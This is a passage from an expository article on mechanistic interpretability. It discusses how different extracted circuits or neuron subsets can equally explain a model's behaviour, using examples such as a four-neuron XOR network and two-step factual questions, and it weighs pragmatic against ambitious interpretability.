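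These tests would mean little if they always showed circuits to be interchangeable. As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers either to copy an answer from the prompt or to recall it from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six models, they first confirmed that these two rules relied on different components. Circuits for different rules then overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated extractions of the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

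For the copying task, the different circuits therefore seem to be one mechanism described in too much detail. If a signal can travel along several routes, a program that removes edges one at a time has to keep one route, and a tiny difference in the data can determine which one. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the edges found in most runs. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of a circuit's accuracy in every model but the smallest. Keeping only the edges found in all five conditions was too strict and preserved only 14% of the accuracy in the largest model.

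The results are consistent with the models containing several independent pathways, but unstable extraction and interchangeable edges within a single pathway could also explain them. Telling these explanations apart would require disabling several circuits in the same model.

A coarser description can make circuits agree for the wrong reasons. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each selected component, instead of only the selected connections, the accuracy of an incomplete circuit rose by up to 85 percentage points. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components were consistent between inputs but barely differed between unrelated tasks, because they contained largely the same blocks of neurons. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied between inputs.

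Different circuits are not always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst makes when extracting a circuit and found that the resulting circuits could not replace one another. A researcher who finds two different circuits therefore has to test whether they are equivalent.

### Confident answers and separate groups of neurons

Another way to measure alternatives in a real language model is to take a small group of neurons and test every part of it. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this with two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with what it had been when the model answered the first step alone. This made the model prefer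 the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models with one to two billion parameters, whereas replacing the activity of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of twelve neurons. The smallest subset that changed the answer ranged from one to eight neurons. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

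These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence as the correct answer's lead in score over the intermediate answer. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was below 4, and in 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory, because the cut-off of 4 was chosen after looking at the first model's results and the confident cases involved partly different questions.

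Simple arithmetic would produce such a pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 1 and their effects add up. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons change the answer, and the 12 neurons contain three separate sets of four. If the lead is 7.5, changing the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight share at least four. The neurons do the same thing in both cases. In Yavuz's data, adding up the effects of single neurons explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. The separate subsets may therefore be parts of one sum, each large enough to cross a threshold, rather than two rival mechanisms.

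Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that an intervention can succeed without revealing what information the neurons carry. In a smaller model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the neurons' activity with their activity on other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons were about equally active whatever the question, so there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

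### Narrowing the set

Preferring the smallest perfect circuit does not always narrow the choice to one. In the four-neuron XOR network, the two pairs tie for smallest, and each omits half of what the network does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves the same point for a simpler system, in which two internal nodes copy the input and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Either node alone is a perfect circuit, and no preference that treats the two alike can choose between them.

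Interventions are better at telling these circuits apart. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets one node to 1, the output becomes 1. A circuit that contains only the other node predicts 0, so it fails. Once the test includes interventions on each node, only the circuit that contains both nodes is perfect. More generally, if at least one candidate answers every question correctly, adding questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it.

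In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates. Several explanations can also have equally high interchange accuracy, as the 159 placements show. *Dead Salmons* adds that if researchers allow very flexible translations between neural activity and an algorithm's intermediate values, interchange accuracy can be high even when the network doesn't implement the algorithm. A stricter test therefore also has to limit how flexible the translation can be.

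Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, a requirement taken from the theory of causal abstraction. Researchers could then leave out a component only if they showed that it had no causal effect. This would rule out both pairs in the XOR network and leave only an account that includes all four neurons. But in a highly redundant model, an explanation that includes everything may be too large for anyone to understand.

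### Whether there has to be one explanation

The pragmatic reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian equations, which are based on different underlying quantities but give identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues give this example and describe a dispute within interpretability. Critics of one method objected that its interventions might activate a normally dormant pathway, and the resulting explanation would then misrepresent the model. Its defenders replied, in part, that the explanation still let people predict and control the model's behaviour.

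This view has become a research programme. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which works towards safety interventions through measurable stand-in tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which aims for a complete understanding of a model's mechanisms. Joshi and colleagues accept that stand-in tasks can be useful, but they say success on one supports stronger conclusions only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail at the real goal.

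Controlling a network can require more knowledge than predicting its outputs. Suppose an engineer wants to stop the four-neuron network from computing XOR, finds the circuit made of $h_1$ and $h_2$, and deletes both neurons. The network still computes XOR with $h_3$ and $h_4$. The engineer's explanation predicted every output correctly but wasn't enough to stop the computation. A pragmatist who cares about control therefore has a reason to look for the other circuit.

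*Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers in this position report all the explanations that fit (for example, "either pathway suffices") rather than pick one arbitrarily. With such a report, the engineer would have known to delete all four neurons.
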